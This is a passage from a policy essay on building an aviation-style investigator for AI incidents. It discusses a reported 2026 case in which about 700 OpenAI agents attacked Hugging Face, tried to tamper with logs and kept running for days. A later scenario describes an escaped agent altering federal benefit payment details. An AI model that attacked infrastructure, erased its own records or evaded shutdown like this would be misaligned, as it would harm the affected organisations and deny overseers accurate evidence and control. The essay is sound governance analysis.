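The objection from Nguyen and colleagues would also apply to a new agency. If its engineers investigated why a model misbehaved, they might explain its training well but say little about the managers who kept the test running. The agency could avoid this by treating management decisions as part of the cause, as the blackout task force did with FirstEnergy's inadequate tree trimming. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, which encourages companies to cooperate. Congress would have to decide whether AI developers should get the same protection.

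An earlier attempt to copy the NTSB is discouraging. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, which had members from government and the technology industry but no subpoena power. In 2024 the board published a report that severely criticized Microsoft's security. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Congress could protect a successor by creating it by statute and giving it subpoena power, as Arnold and Llerena want.

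Even a well-designed board would need a rule for suspected crimes. Giving the board priority settles who leads when the cause is clearly technical. But if a foreign intelligence service might be responsible, the FBI would want the same logs on the same day, and the board would need a clause for handing over the lead, like the one Congress wrote for the NTSB in 2000.

### How far does the comparison with aviation hold?

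AI investigators can sometimes repeat an incident under different conditions, whereas the Flight 800 investigators could not repeat the flight with a different fuel gauge. CyberScoop reports that when OpenAI tested its models with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the setting mattered as well as the training.

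But a repeat can miss rare behaviour, because models do not give the same output every time. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 run out of 100 in the laboratory, but in 1 out of 10,000 with the safer setup. An investigator who ran the safer setup 1,000 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Incidents involving hundreds of agents that influence one another are even harder to reproduce, and trying to do so with an internet connection would be reckless.

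The FBI and a safety investigator could work on identical copies of the evidence, as in the 2003 blackout. They would first have to get the logs, however. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, saw only what OpenAI allowed. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. The alerts in May and June fell outside it. He also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, so investigators cannot assume that such records are complete.

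Independent access was still valuable. The first public accounts suggested one or two agents, but the outside review found roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI released its own report the same day.

The developer is the main witness, the best expert and a possible culprit. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and that its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. In October it fired three researchers who, according to Nguyen and colleagues, had raised alarms about its internal processes. One of the three believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Whatever the reasons for the firings, an investigator would have wanted to interview these researchers early and under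 legal protection.

Investigators may even depend on a suspect's products. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety rules blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. If one of those commercial models had been OpenAI's, Hugging Face would have unknowingly sent its evidence to the company responsible.

The biggest difference from a plane crash is that the AI system may still be running. OpenAI found the last active version of its research models 13 days after Hugging Face's announcement. So someone must be able to order that everything be copied and the system then paused, because a shutdown can erase evidence, as FirstEnergy's restart may have done in 2003. An agency that arrives with a subpoena three months later would be too late to do either.

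### The first 72 hours

In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials said that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could let AI agents into government networks. Suppose a contractor that pays benefits for a federal agency finds that something has altered thousands of bank details. The speed of the changes suggests an AI agent. It may belong to a foreign intelligence service, be the contractor's own assistant gone wrong, or have escaped from a laboratory's test.

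On the first day, the agency reports the breach to CISA and the FBI. CISA can order federal agencies to disconnect the affected system, and the FBI opens a criminal case because this looks like theft. Neither has priority over the other. The contractor wants to rebuild its servers so that people get paid, but the FBI wants to copy them first. The contractor and the FBI can probably agree on the order within hours if someone asks before the rebuilding starts.

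By evening, investigators have traced the connection to computers rented by an AI developer. The FBI can ask the cloud company to preserve the account's records for 90 days while agents seek a court order. It is much less clear that this request would cover the developer's training history or staff messages, and prosecutors would need a subpoena for those.

On the second day, the developer says that no customer was involved and that the agent came from an internal test. This fits autonomous behaviour, but an employee or someone with a stolen password could have started the test on purpose, and only the developer's account records can show whether that happened. Because there is a criminal case, the developer's lawyers advise its engineers not to talk. California's 24-hour reporting deadline does not apply, since nobody is in imminent danger of death or injury. If the incident counts as critical,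 the company has about two weeks to report it.

On the third day, the FBI begins to doubt that anyone intended the theft. After a plane crash, it could leave the rest of the investigation to the NTSB, but no safety investigator exists to take over this one. The FTC could open an inquiry into the developer's promises, and several attorneys general might do the same, but they would wait weeks for the documents they demanded.

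By then, the urgent decision is whether to stop every copy of the model. The rule of weighing a false alarm against a missed danger would justify a pause of a few days well before anyone could fairly accuse the developer, an employee or a foreign government. CISA can keep federal agencies from connecting to the model. Under the laws in force in December 2026, the developer would probably decide whether to switch it off for everyone else, unless a court or the White House intervened.
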